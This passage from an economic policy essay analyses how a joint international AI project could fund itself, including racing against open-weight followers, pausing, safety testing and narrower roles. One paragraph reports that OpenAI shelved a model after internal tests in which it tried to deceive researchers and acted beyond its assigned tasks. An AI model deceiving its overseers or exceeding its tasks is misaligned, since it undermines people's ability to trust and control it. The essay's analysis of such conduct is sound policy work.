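### Followers at a fixed time and at a fixed distance

Faster progress also costs money, and whether the project earns that money back depends on how the open-weight developers respond. They might stay a fixed *time* behind, for example because they need four months to copy a new method and train a model with it. In that case, the faster the project moves, the further ahead it gets in those four months. Or they might stay a fixed *distance* behind in capability, for example because they distil each new model and always get to within two units of it. Then the free model improves as fast as the project's own.

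The table assumes that the project pays $45 billion a year whatever it does, plus $5 billion for each unit of yearly progress.

| Progress per year | Yearly cost | Revenue if followers are four months behind | Revenue if followers are two units behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | $50bn | $8bn | $50bn |
| 6 units | $75bn | $50bn | $50bn |
| 9 units | $90bn | $75bn | $50bn |
| 13.5 units | $112.5bn | $112.5bn | $50bn |

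If followers are four months behind, the project doesn't quite break even by going 50% faster, because the extra speed costs $15 billion. It has to go more than twice as fast to break even. If each unit of progress cost more than about $8.3 billion, it couldn't break even at any speed.

If followers are two units behind, racing adds to the loss. The project would do better to slow to 1 unit a year, provided that the followers slowed down with it.

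Even when followers are a fixed time behind, lost revenue would mostly push projects to speed up if they had been moving slowly for safety. Dall'Ara and Sartori's result that a free model can leave the reward for extra quality unchanged implies that a project already moving at its most profitable speed has nothing to gain from going faster, because its next improvement would still cost more than it earned. But a project that had been moving more slowly for safety could earn more by speeding up, and a loss would give it a reason to do so.

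### Which kind of follower fits the evidence

When the frontier moves at a steady pace, followers who trail it by a fixed time also trail it by a fixed distance. The two patterns differ only when the pace changes, and Epoch AI finds such a change in September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. On its index, the frontier rose by 6 points a year for ordinary models and has risen by 14 points a year since then. If followers stayed a fixed distance behind, their lag in time should have fallen by more than half, whereas if they stayed a fixed time behind, the gap in points should have more than doubled.

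The next table uses the scores that Epoch AI published with this finding to compare some notable open-weight models with the best closed model available when each was released.

| Open-weight model | Release | Gap in points | Time since a closed model first scored as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 1.0 | 1 month |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 3.0 | 1 month |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 | 7 months |
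| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 6.9 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 10.5 | 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 5.2 | 4 months |

The gap clearly didn't stay fixed, since it was wider for every later model than for Llama 3.1, the only model in the table from before the change of pace. But the lag didn't stay fixed either, and the scores are uncertain by a few points in each direction, which is enough to move a lag by months.

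A second index gives steadier lags. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis and finds that Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at launch. If the frontier's pace changed as much on this index as on Epoch AI's, later models that trailed by a fixed number of points should have been about 30 days behind. But DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 95, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 and Amazon's Ergo 175. These lags look much more like a fixed delay than a fixed gap in score, though they vary considerably.

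Some evidence suggests instead that open-weight developers follow at a fixed distance in capability, so their lag in months shrinks as the frontier speeds up. They took 16 months to pass the original GPT-4, but Kimi K3 was only about four months behind, and the frontier had sped up in between. However, open-weight developers were just getting started in 2023, so much of the drop probably came from new companies learning to train large models. The comparison also spans several generations of tests, and Cloutier and colleagues warn that every test is a product of its era.

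A fixed lag of very roughly three to seven months seems the better approximation, but a project could not base a budget on it. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. The gap can also change within weeks. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), GLM-5.2 matched a model only 3.4 months older in mid-June, yet it scored 51 against 60 for Anthropic's Fable 5, which had come out a week earlier. By Epoch AI's scores, Kimi K3 then halved the gap within a month. A project with fixed yearly bills would still have to pay them when the gap was small.

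Lags measured at launch also understate how far behind open-weight models are, because the lag normally grows by a day for every day without a new open-weight release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. The lag is also longer in some fields, such as hacking, where Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months. In the example, a lag that long would let the project cover its costs without any extra speed.

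The cause of a speed-up may matter as well. The one in 2024 came from a new method, which other developers copied within months. Forethought's project would train on three or ten times as much computing as anyone otherwise would, and a follower with a small budget can't easily copy that. The lag might then grow as well as the gap, at least until followers had distilled the new model. So racing might pay better for a very well-funded project than it has for today's laboratories, which is a problem for anyone who wants that project to go slowly.

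### When competition encourages innovation and when it discourages it

Economists have long disagreed about whether competition makes companies innovate more. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) compared British firms' patents from 1973 to 1994 with the level of competition in their industries. Innovation was highest where competition was moderate.

Their explanation is that the effect of competition depends on how closely matched the companies in an industry are. When two are level, strong competition leaves both with little profit, so each has a good reason to pull ahead. When one is far behind, strong competition discourages it from trying to catch up, because success would win it only a share of a low-profit market.

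In their theory, the leader never gets more than one step ahead, because whenever it takes another step, the follower automatically learns the leader's previous technology. The leader therefore gains nothing from a further step. This is the case of a follower at a fixed distance, and the leader stops racing, as in the table.

The theory suggests that lost revenue would affect an American-led project and a middle-power project differently. An American-led project would start with the best laboratories and would want to pull further ahead of the free models, if it could. A middle-power project would start behind and have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to win a share of a crowded market, so a fall in its expected revenue would more likely lead it to give up on the frontier than to race.

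The theory isn't a perfect fit, because it assumes that the follower also wants profit, and some developers that give their models away don't. Patents in British industry decades ago are also only distantly related to AI releases.

### Using the lead to pause or to sell

The commercial reason for having a lead conflicts with the safety reason. Forethought wants the project to have a lead so that it can pause when AI becomes dangerous, and accepts that larger training runs would bring AGI sooner in exchange for the ability to stop and start. But a project that depends on sales earns money from its lead only by releasing models that are better than the free ones, and a pause uses up that lead.

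In the example, suppose the project pauses for four months while the open-weight developers catch up. The gap shrinks steadily from 2 to nothing, so the project earns about $8 billion instead of $17 billion. If the developers then drop back to four months behind, the project needs another four months to reopen the gap and loses a further $8 billion. The pause costs about $17 billion in total, a third of a year's revenue. It would cost much more if the developers overtook the project during the pause.

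Safety testing uses up the lead in the same way. Suppose followers working independently take six months to match a model after the project finishes training it. If the project tests the model for two months before releasing it, customers see a lag of four months and a gap of 2. If it skips the tests, they see a lag of six months and a gap of 3. Skipping the tests therefore closes the whole $25 billion shortfall without extra chips. For a project short of money, this would be a much easier way to race than building another data centre.

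Forethought's draft treaty offers some protection against pressure to race. It requires the project to follow a scaling policy, approved by two-thirds of members, that sets conditions for developing more capable models. Two-thirds of the founders must also approve deploying a model, so any four of the nine could block a release.

The smaller founders, such as New Zealand, would also lose less money by voting for more testing. If testing cost the project $25 billion a year in profit, the United States would lose $13 billion of that through its 52% stake, while the other eight founders would lose about $0.5 billion each on average. But companies can refuse to buy shares at the next stage, so the project would still have an incentive to show them impressive results before each sale.

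The conflict also affects which products the project builds. Forethought hopes the project would first develop uses of AI with less economic and military value, and ban some dangerous ones. These restrictions could easily rule out the work that customers would pay most for.

### How private laboratories handle the same conflict

Private laboratories already have to choose between releasing models quickly and taking more time over safety. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Kitson. A six-month pause would not necessarily have cost Anthropic 80% of its sales, because many customers move to the newest Claude when it comes out and would otherwise have kept paying for the old one. Demirer and colleagues saw customers switch in this way when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Still, little of the company's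 income comes from models old enough to have a free equivalent.

Anthropic told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less cautious competitors, and that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). These warnings show that Anthropic sees caution as a possible commercial disadvantage, though they are routine and don't show that it has cut corners.

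Anthropic has more formal protection from this pressure than most companies. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must by law balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI, and a trust with no financial stake can generally elect a majority of its directors. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a critical commentary by Mowshowitz (2026), concludes that Anthropic won't slow frontier AI development on its own. It adds that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A joint project founded for a worthy purpose might reason the same way if it had competitors and bills to pay.

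OpenAI has shown that a commercial developer can hold back a model. In late September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, so customers would probably have wanted the model.

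The timing may have made the decision easier. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it had new products to sell. A developer whose newest model was eight months old would have found it harder to cancel the next one. OpenAI's revenue was roughly flat over the following two months, but this isn't a measure of what the cancellation cost, because GPT-6.2's poor reception and stronger closed rivals could explain it equally well.

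The pressure seems to be growing as models get more capable. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believe that the strongest internal models can be released safely, and staff who understand the consequences fear that executives will choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it may hold back even when this costs it money, and that it had delayed training a recent model so that it could improve security.

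The sources are anonymous, and fears about what executives will do aren't evidence that they have done it. But the account matters for a joint project like Forethought's, because the same companies would probably build its models. Their staff would bring the same disagreements, and the companies might want to release models quickly if their pay depended on sales.

Some insiders told Mills that the strongest models should stay inside the companies, which would sell products made with them in areas such as science and mathematics. A joint project could try this too, which would let it earn something from a model too dangerous to release. But keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, as Anthropic pointed out, and the project would still have a commercial reason to train the next one quickly.

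### Why a joint project might have more room to slow down

Much of the pressure on private laboratories comes from competing with each other. A project that was the only frontier seller would have more freedom. It would not face the closed rival in the earlier example, which would cut its revenue from $50 billion a year to $19 billion. It could also pause with less risk, because no other company could take its customers with a better model.

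The laboratories' statements support this reply. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wants any slowdown to apply across the industry, and Mills reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. Such statements are convenient for companies that continue to compete, but companies willing to slow down if their rivals had to would probably make them too.

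A ban on outside training might help even more by slowing the followers. If it cut their progress from 6 units a year to 3, the project, at its existing speed, would widen the gap from 2 units to 3 in four months. It could then slow to 3 units a year and keep that gap. This depends on the ban working, so the project might have to wait some time to find out whether it could slow down without the gap shrinking.

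Governments can also cover the shortfall directly, which in the example is $25 billion a year. If the founders in Forethought's design split it according to their shares, the United States would pay $19.4 billion and the other eight about $0.7 billion each on average. That would let the project keep its existing speed and safety tests. Alternatively, the founders could promise to cover only the cost of pauses, at about $17 billion for each four-month pause. This would be cheaper in years without a pause, and it would remove the financial reason to continue when the project's scientists wanted to stop.

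Such a promise would have to be in place before anyone needed it, because a project that asked its members for more money in the middle of a pause would have nothing new to show them. A cash reserve would be quicker to use. Fried reports that Anthropic had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, about $10 billion less than it had raised. That much would cover seven long pauses for a joint project that otherwise broke even. But Anthropic needs its money for computing bills, and finance ministers might not leave $130 billion untouched for long.

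Followers that learn from the project's models would also slow down when the project did. If their progress fell from 6 units a year to 2 when they had nothing new to distil, a four-month pause would reduce the gap only from 2 to about 1.3, and the project would lose less than $3 billion during the pause instead of $8 billion. Delaying a model's release for testing would also cost less, because followers couldn't learn from the model until customers could use it.

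It isn't clear how much followers depend on distillation. Customers breaking Anthropic's rules accounted for 5–7% of its revenue, or roughly $2 billion over nine months, and some outside experts think much of that was for distillation. If even half of it was, followers paid about $1 billion for a frontier model's answers and would presumably make slower progress without them.

As with secrecy, this helps only if the developers of free models have no other strong model to distil. If a middle-power project paused alone, those developers could distil other projects' models instead, and the project would lose any lead over them almost as quickly as if they had never learned from its models.

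## What a narrower role would look like and how it could be funded

If a joint project can't close its deficit by racing, or if racing seems too dangerous, it can take a narrower role. It could narrow its *market* by building the best model it can and selling it to only a few customers. Or it could narrow its *capability* by giving up on the most advanced general models and specializing in something smaller. The choice greatly affects the budget because training a frontier model is a fixed cost, which only the second option avoids.

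Anthropic already sells the same underlying model in two versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to its product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can buy Fable, which has safeguards that block risky work in hacking and biology. Only organisations Anthropic has vetted for cyber defence or life-science research can use Mythos. On a test of scientific research by computer, Mythos scores 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, so most customers lose very little by using the public version.

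Leicht's budget for a middle-power project, $500 billion over four years ($125 billion a year), gives a rough idea of what a full frontier programme costs. Some narrower roles would cost nearly as much, and others less than a fiftieth of that.

### Selling only the hardest tasks

A project could stay at the frontier and leave routine work to cheap models. Its customers would be drug companies, chip designers, engineering firms and others with problems that those models can't solve. Interconnects expects closed models to pull well ahead of open ones on long, specialised tasks in fields such as law and health care.

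This role would save only a modest share of the cost. Suppose that in a full programme 40% of the chips serve customers, and that the hardest tasks need only a quarter of those. Serving only those tasks would save 30% of the roughly $290 billion that Leicht budgets for chips and buildings, or about $87 billion. The project would still cost about $103 billion a year, or 83% of the cost of the full programme.

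In the earlier example of a customer with 95 routine queries and 5 hard ones, the routine queries brought in 28% of the revenue. A project that could still charge for routine queries and roughly broke even would lose more revenue by dropping them than it would save in costs. So the narrower role makes sense mainly for a project that has already lost its routine work to open-weight models.

Cheap models could then become useful to the project. Interconnects predicts that the most successful open models will be small ones that work as tools for closed models, doing repetitive steps for as little as a hundredth of the cost. Suppose a job needs $100 of supervision by the frontier model and $100 of routine work. If open models do the routine work for $1, the job costs $101 instead of $200. The project still earns $100, and customers may order more such jobs.

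But once cheap models can do the supervision too, the project has to find harder tasks. Its model must still be enough better than the cheap ones for its revenue to cover very large fixed costs, so this role does little to reduce the pressure to race. The project would also give up its ordinary users. It would then have fewer customers, who could bargain harder, and few voters would use the model they were helping to pay for.

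### Certified systems for regulated industries

Brookings sees the best opening for middle powers where buyers care who operates a system and under which country's laws, such as in hospitals, power grids, water systems, railways and ports. A regulator or insurer might reject a Chinese controller in a power station however low its price. Brookings would still let members use foreign open-weight models where they can adapt them securely and cheaply. The project would then mainly sell the assurance around the model.

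To provide that assurance, the project has to define the job (say, spotting dangerous combinations of drugs), fix one version of the system, test it on realistic cases, monitor it in use and pay compensation if it fails. A tester who finds no errors in n independent cases can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a system makes fewer than one error in 1,000 cases therefore takes about 3,000 cases without a mistake, and showing fewer than one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. The project has to test again after any substantial change to the model, so customers in these industries may prefer a product that changes slowly, and the project wouldn't need a new model every few months.

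A narrower project might cost about $2.2 billion a year, less than 2% of Leicht's budget. This illustrative figure assumes $1 billion for 2,000 staff at $500,000 each, about $660 million for 50,000 chips at $1.50 an hour, and $500 million for testing and compensation. If customers feared hidden behaviour in foreign weights, the project could train its own base model below Forethought's proposed limit for about another $1 billion. Brookings estimates several hundred billion dollars for industrial AI, but that is for a much larger effort, which includes energy, chips and the adaptation of whole industries.

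When cheap models improve, the project can build on them for free instead of competing with them. But a cloud company that wants to certify the same model gets the same benefit. Brookings thinks a lasting advantage would come from data on how machines and services run. Nobody can get this data by distilling a general chatbot, and factories can use it to train a shared model without sending the raw data off site.

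In this role, the project would give up its place at the frontier and any chance of large profits from AGI. If it did well, a foreign company might try to buy it. Chatham House regards Google's purchase of the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014 as a major strategic loss for Britain. Tan and colleagues mention Silo, a Finnish AI company that used public supercomputers and then became part of the American chipmaker AMD. Members could keep a veto over any sale. A conflict of interest would be harder to deal with, since the governments that own the seller would also write the safety rules and could easily write ones that only their own product meets.

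### Restricted security and scientific work for governments

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in an operating system with a reputation for security. Anthropic wanted such flaws repaired before attackers had models that could find them. By June about 200 organisations had access, including the American government, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Opens Up Its Most Powerful AI Model To All*. OpenAI similarly planned to limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

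Sales were evidently not the main purpose. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, or about $2 million for each of the first 50 or so organisations. If 200 organisations each spent $2 million a year, they would bring in $400 million, less than 1% of Anthropic's current annualised revenue. Restricting access hasn't kept the price up. Anthropic set a price of $125 per million output tokens for using Mythos Preview beyond the free credits. It charged $50 for Mythos 5 in June and now charges $40 for Mythos 5.2, the same as for the public version.

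The value to governments could be far greater than the revenue. Anthropic suggests cybercrime might cost the world around $500 billion a year, though it admits this is hard to estimate. If better defences prevented 5% of that, they would save $25 billion a year, about 60 times the $400 million. Most of the savings would go to people and companies that had never used the model.

The findings about cryptography are a more extreme case. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the American government, restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. A government would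 pay a great deal to learn of such a weakness early, but a company couldn't sell the details widely without helping attackers.

The statement does not mention the companies telling any other government. In a joint project, member governments could learn of such discoveries from their own researchers instead of depending on what Washington chose to share. This is a good reason for middle powers to want a project, but a weak one for the United States, which already gets the information from private companies.

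The cost of a narrower role depends on whether the project trains its own frontier model. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning, so the project probably couldn't train a cheap specialised model that was equally good at hacking. If it trained a general frontier model and served almost nobody outside government, it would need almost none of the chips that serve customers. On the same assumptions as before, it would still cost about 77% of a full programme, or $96 billion a year.

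A much cheaper version would buy restricted access from several private laboratories, warn members about dangerous flaws and organise repairs. Anthropic suggests that an independent body, bringing together public and private organisations, might eventually be best placed to do this kind of work. This version would cost under $1 billion a year, including $400 million for model use and a similar amount for staff.

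The members of such a body would, however, depend on the laboratories and the American government. After June's export order made Mythos 5 unavailable, Anthropic said it had restored access for some American organisations with the government's approval. Anthropic also keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days by default to monitor safety, which a foreign defence ministry might find hard to accept.

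When cheap models improve, governments need more help with defence, and the project offers them a head start. If open-weight models are six or seven months behind in hacking, defenders have about that long to find and repair flaws. If the lag shrank to a few weeks, restricted access would be worth much less. A project with its own model would therefore still have to stay ahead, but it wouldn't need to widen the gap to please customers.

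A narrower project would give up broad public use, and secrecy could hide poor work from voters and auditors. Members' intelligence agencies might want to keep some software flaws secret to exploit them. The project would need a rule on when to tell software makers about a flaw, and its members would find it easier to agree on this rule before the project found a flaw worth exploiting.

### Research, testing and verification without frontier training

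The fourth role is to study and test other developers' models. Governments would be the main buyers, along with insurers and developers that need a test result before they can sell a model. Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to large computers. A joint body ten times that size would cost roughly $0.9 billion a year, about 0.7% of Leicht's budget.

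A narrower project could also develop ways to check that countries keep agreements about AI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a unit for this inside a centralised project, but the unit could operate without the rest of that project. For example, to enforce Forethought's limit on training, inspectors would have to detect whether a developer had used about 100,000 chips for ten months. Such a cluster uses well over 100 megawatts, so it is hard to hide. But the chips could be serving customers rather than training a model, so inspectors would also need trustworthy records of how the chips had been used.

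Better cheap models would both help and burden this body. Researchers can study the inner workings of an open-weight model without permission. But the body would have more capable models to test, and if one did badly, nobody could recall the copies people had already downloaded. For closed models, the body would need either the developer's cooperation or a law that gave it access.

If the body took a narrower role, its members would give up their own model and most of the benefits for industry and independence. The body might also lose touch with the latest methods, since researchers who want to train the largest models would work elsewhere.

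Its budget might not keep up either. Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, plans to give the AI Security Institute £60 million a year until 2029/30. If the cost of leading training runs grows 2.4-fold a year, as the *Blueprint* projects, the institute's budget as a share of that cost will by then have fallen to about a thirty-sixth of its 2025/26 level. Testing costs needn't rise as fast as training costs, but competition for researchers will probably push up salaries.

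### What members lose when the project leaves the frontier

Forethought wants an international project mainly because it could slow AI development and keep any one country from controlling the technology. Its design would give every founding government access to kill switches for the project's data centres. If the technology allowed it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. A project that only certified hospital software would have no dangerous weights to protect. It couldn't slow frontier development by pausing its own work, and its members wouldn't share control of the most powerful systems.

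This is a serious objection to an American-led project narrowing its capability, but not to it narrowing its market. A project with a frontier model and 200 customers can pause just as well as one with 200 million, and it loses less revenue when it does. If slowing down is the project's main purpose, its members have good reason to prefer a frontier model with few customers, provided they will pay for it.

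A middle-power project would give up less control over frontier AI by taking a narrower role, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could continue their work whatever it decided. It would still lose some independence and bargaining power. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that a partnership can have influence without dominating the frontier, but that only frontier-competitive models would make its members less dependent on others.

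Chatham House notes that the Netherlands has bargaining power because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. A certification or testing body would have similar power only if developers couldn't easily do without its approval.

A project could even keep the power to slow frontier AI development without training models itself. It could be an inspectorate that grants or refuses permission to exceed Forethought's training limit, while private companies build the models. This would lose some of the benefits of a monopoly because the companies would still compete, but the inspectorate could refuse permission to all of them at once.

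Governments can already hold back models they didn't build. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The administration also asked the laboratories to pause their work on breaking encryption, though it is unclear whether all of them did. The American government can make such demands because the companies are in its jurisdiction. European inspectors could delay a model's release in Europe, but they couldn't stop a training run in California unless the United States let them.

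Leaving the frontier would also be hard to reverse. If Leicht is right that delay adds about $100 billion to the cost every six months, few governments would pay to return after several years away. The project could keep a research team and train smaller models to preserve some skills. The *Blueprint* notes that even a partnership that missed the frontier would leave its members with skilled people, useful data and computers. But a team that had spent years on billion-dollar models might take a long time to learn to build much larger ones.

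### What could replace sales revenue

Any of these roles could earn some money from customers, but none could rely on sales alone. The table shows what other sources might raise. I invented the rates and applied them to actual or planned spending where possible.

| Source | Example | Raised per year |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-year contributions | 0.1% of the EU's economic output | $17bn |
| Purchase commitments | 0.1% of what EU public bodies buy | $2.3bn |
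| Levy on AI sales | 1% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's current sales | $1.2bn |
| Levy on computing | 5 cents per chip-hour at the seven planned EU gigafactories | $0.3bn |
| Testing fees | $2 million for each of 80 models | $0.16bn |

Only contributions could plausibly pay for a frontier model with few customers. Such a project would cost $96–103 billion a year, about 0.6% of the EU's economic output, though members outside the EU could share the cost. Several smaller sources of funding could together pay for the cheaper roles.

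### Multi-year contributions

Member governments would promise fixed payments for, say, five years. Better cheap models would then have no immediate effect on the project's income, but finance ministers would ask about them when the promises came up for renewal. The project could stagger the renewal dates to avoid losing several members at once. If five countries paid equal amounts and renewed in different years, one departure would remove a fifth of the contributions, and the other countries' payments would stay fixed until their own renewals.

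This protects the project from the market but exposes it to budget politics. A new government might prefer to spend the money on pensions, or keep the payment flat for years while costs rise. The Brookings proposal would give members a reason to keep paying by granting them rights to shared computers and intellectual property in return for their contributions.

Guaranteed money also weakens market discipline, because the project can survive without making anything that people want. Tan and colleagues argue that national AI laboratories have powerful supercomputers but have produced publicly funded models that hardly anyone uses. To address this, members could pay part of their contributions as credits to hospitals and ministries, which could spend them on either the project or an approved rival. If most chose the rival, the members would know well before the next renewal that something was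 wrong.

### Purchase commitments

Members could instead promise to buy a set amount from the project each year, using money already in the budgets of hospitals, railways and ministries. Brookings reports that EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. A thousandth of that would pay for the certification role as costed above. Banks would also lend against signed contracts, so the project could start work before it had a finished product. A frontier project at $96 billion a year would need about 4% of all EU public purchasing, which is too much for governments to sensibly promise.

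If a cheap model improves after a hospital has signed a contract with the project, the hospital may have to keep paying the old price. The contract could protect the hospital by setting a performance standard and capping the price at, say, 30% above that of the cheapest certified alternative. The hospital would then pay less if that alternative became much cheaper, but the project's revenue would again be uncertain. Without such a clause, customers would be locked in and the project would have less reason to improve.

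World Trade Organization and EU rules also restrict discrimination against some foreign suppliers, so Brookings would rely on security exceptions. A proposed EU law from June 2026 would let public bodies consider more than price when buying cloud and AI services, but Brookings doubts that the current draft would change many decisions.

### Levies on AI sales or computing

A levy would make AI companies pay, although they would probably pass much of the cost on to their customers. A levy on sales would bring in less if customers switched to cheap models and spent less, so the project would face much the same risk as if it sold AI itself. A levy on computing would be safer because running an open model takes about as many chips as running a closed one of similar size. Its income would hold up as long as people kept using more computing.

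A levy of 5 cents per chip-hour would add about 3% to a price of $1.50. The seven gigafactories alone would raise enough to fund more than three bodies the size of Britain's AI Security Institute. But companies could move their computing to countries outside the scheme, and members could tax only the sales Anthropic and OpenAI make within their borders. Brookings notes that new sources of EU revenue require unanimity and national ratification, so one government could block an EU-level levy.

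A levy on computing would also give a safety body a financial reason not to recommend limits on large training runs, since its income would fall if governments adopted them. Members could avoid this by guaranteeing the body a fixed budget and keeping any surplus from the levy in a reserve for years when the levy falls short.

### Testing fees

Fees would make developers pay for testing their models. A $2 million fee is tiny compared with the $6.6 billion that the *Blueprint* expects a leading training run to cost in 2028, but it could be a serious burden for a university. The 80 fees in the table would cover only about a fifth of the costs of a testing body ten times the size of Britain's, so governments would still have to pay for most of it.

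More cheap models would require more tests but might not bring in more fees. A foreign developer that gives its model away has little reason to pay. Members could charge the companies that host the model instead, but each would prefer to wait for another to pay. A levy on computing would be a better way to fund tests of open-weight models.

The tester might also go easy on developers whose fees it needed. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could switch to an agency that gave higher ratings. To avoid this, developers could pay into a common fund, and the project could decide who tested which model. A developer that disliked a result then couldn't switch testers, and the tester would lose no income by reporting an unfavorable result.
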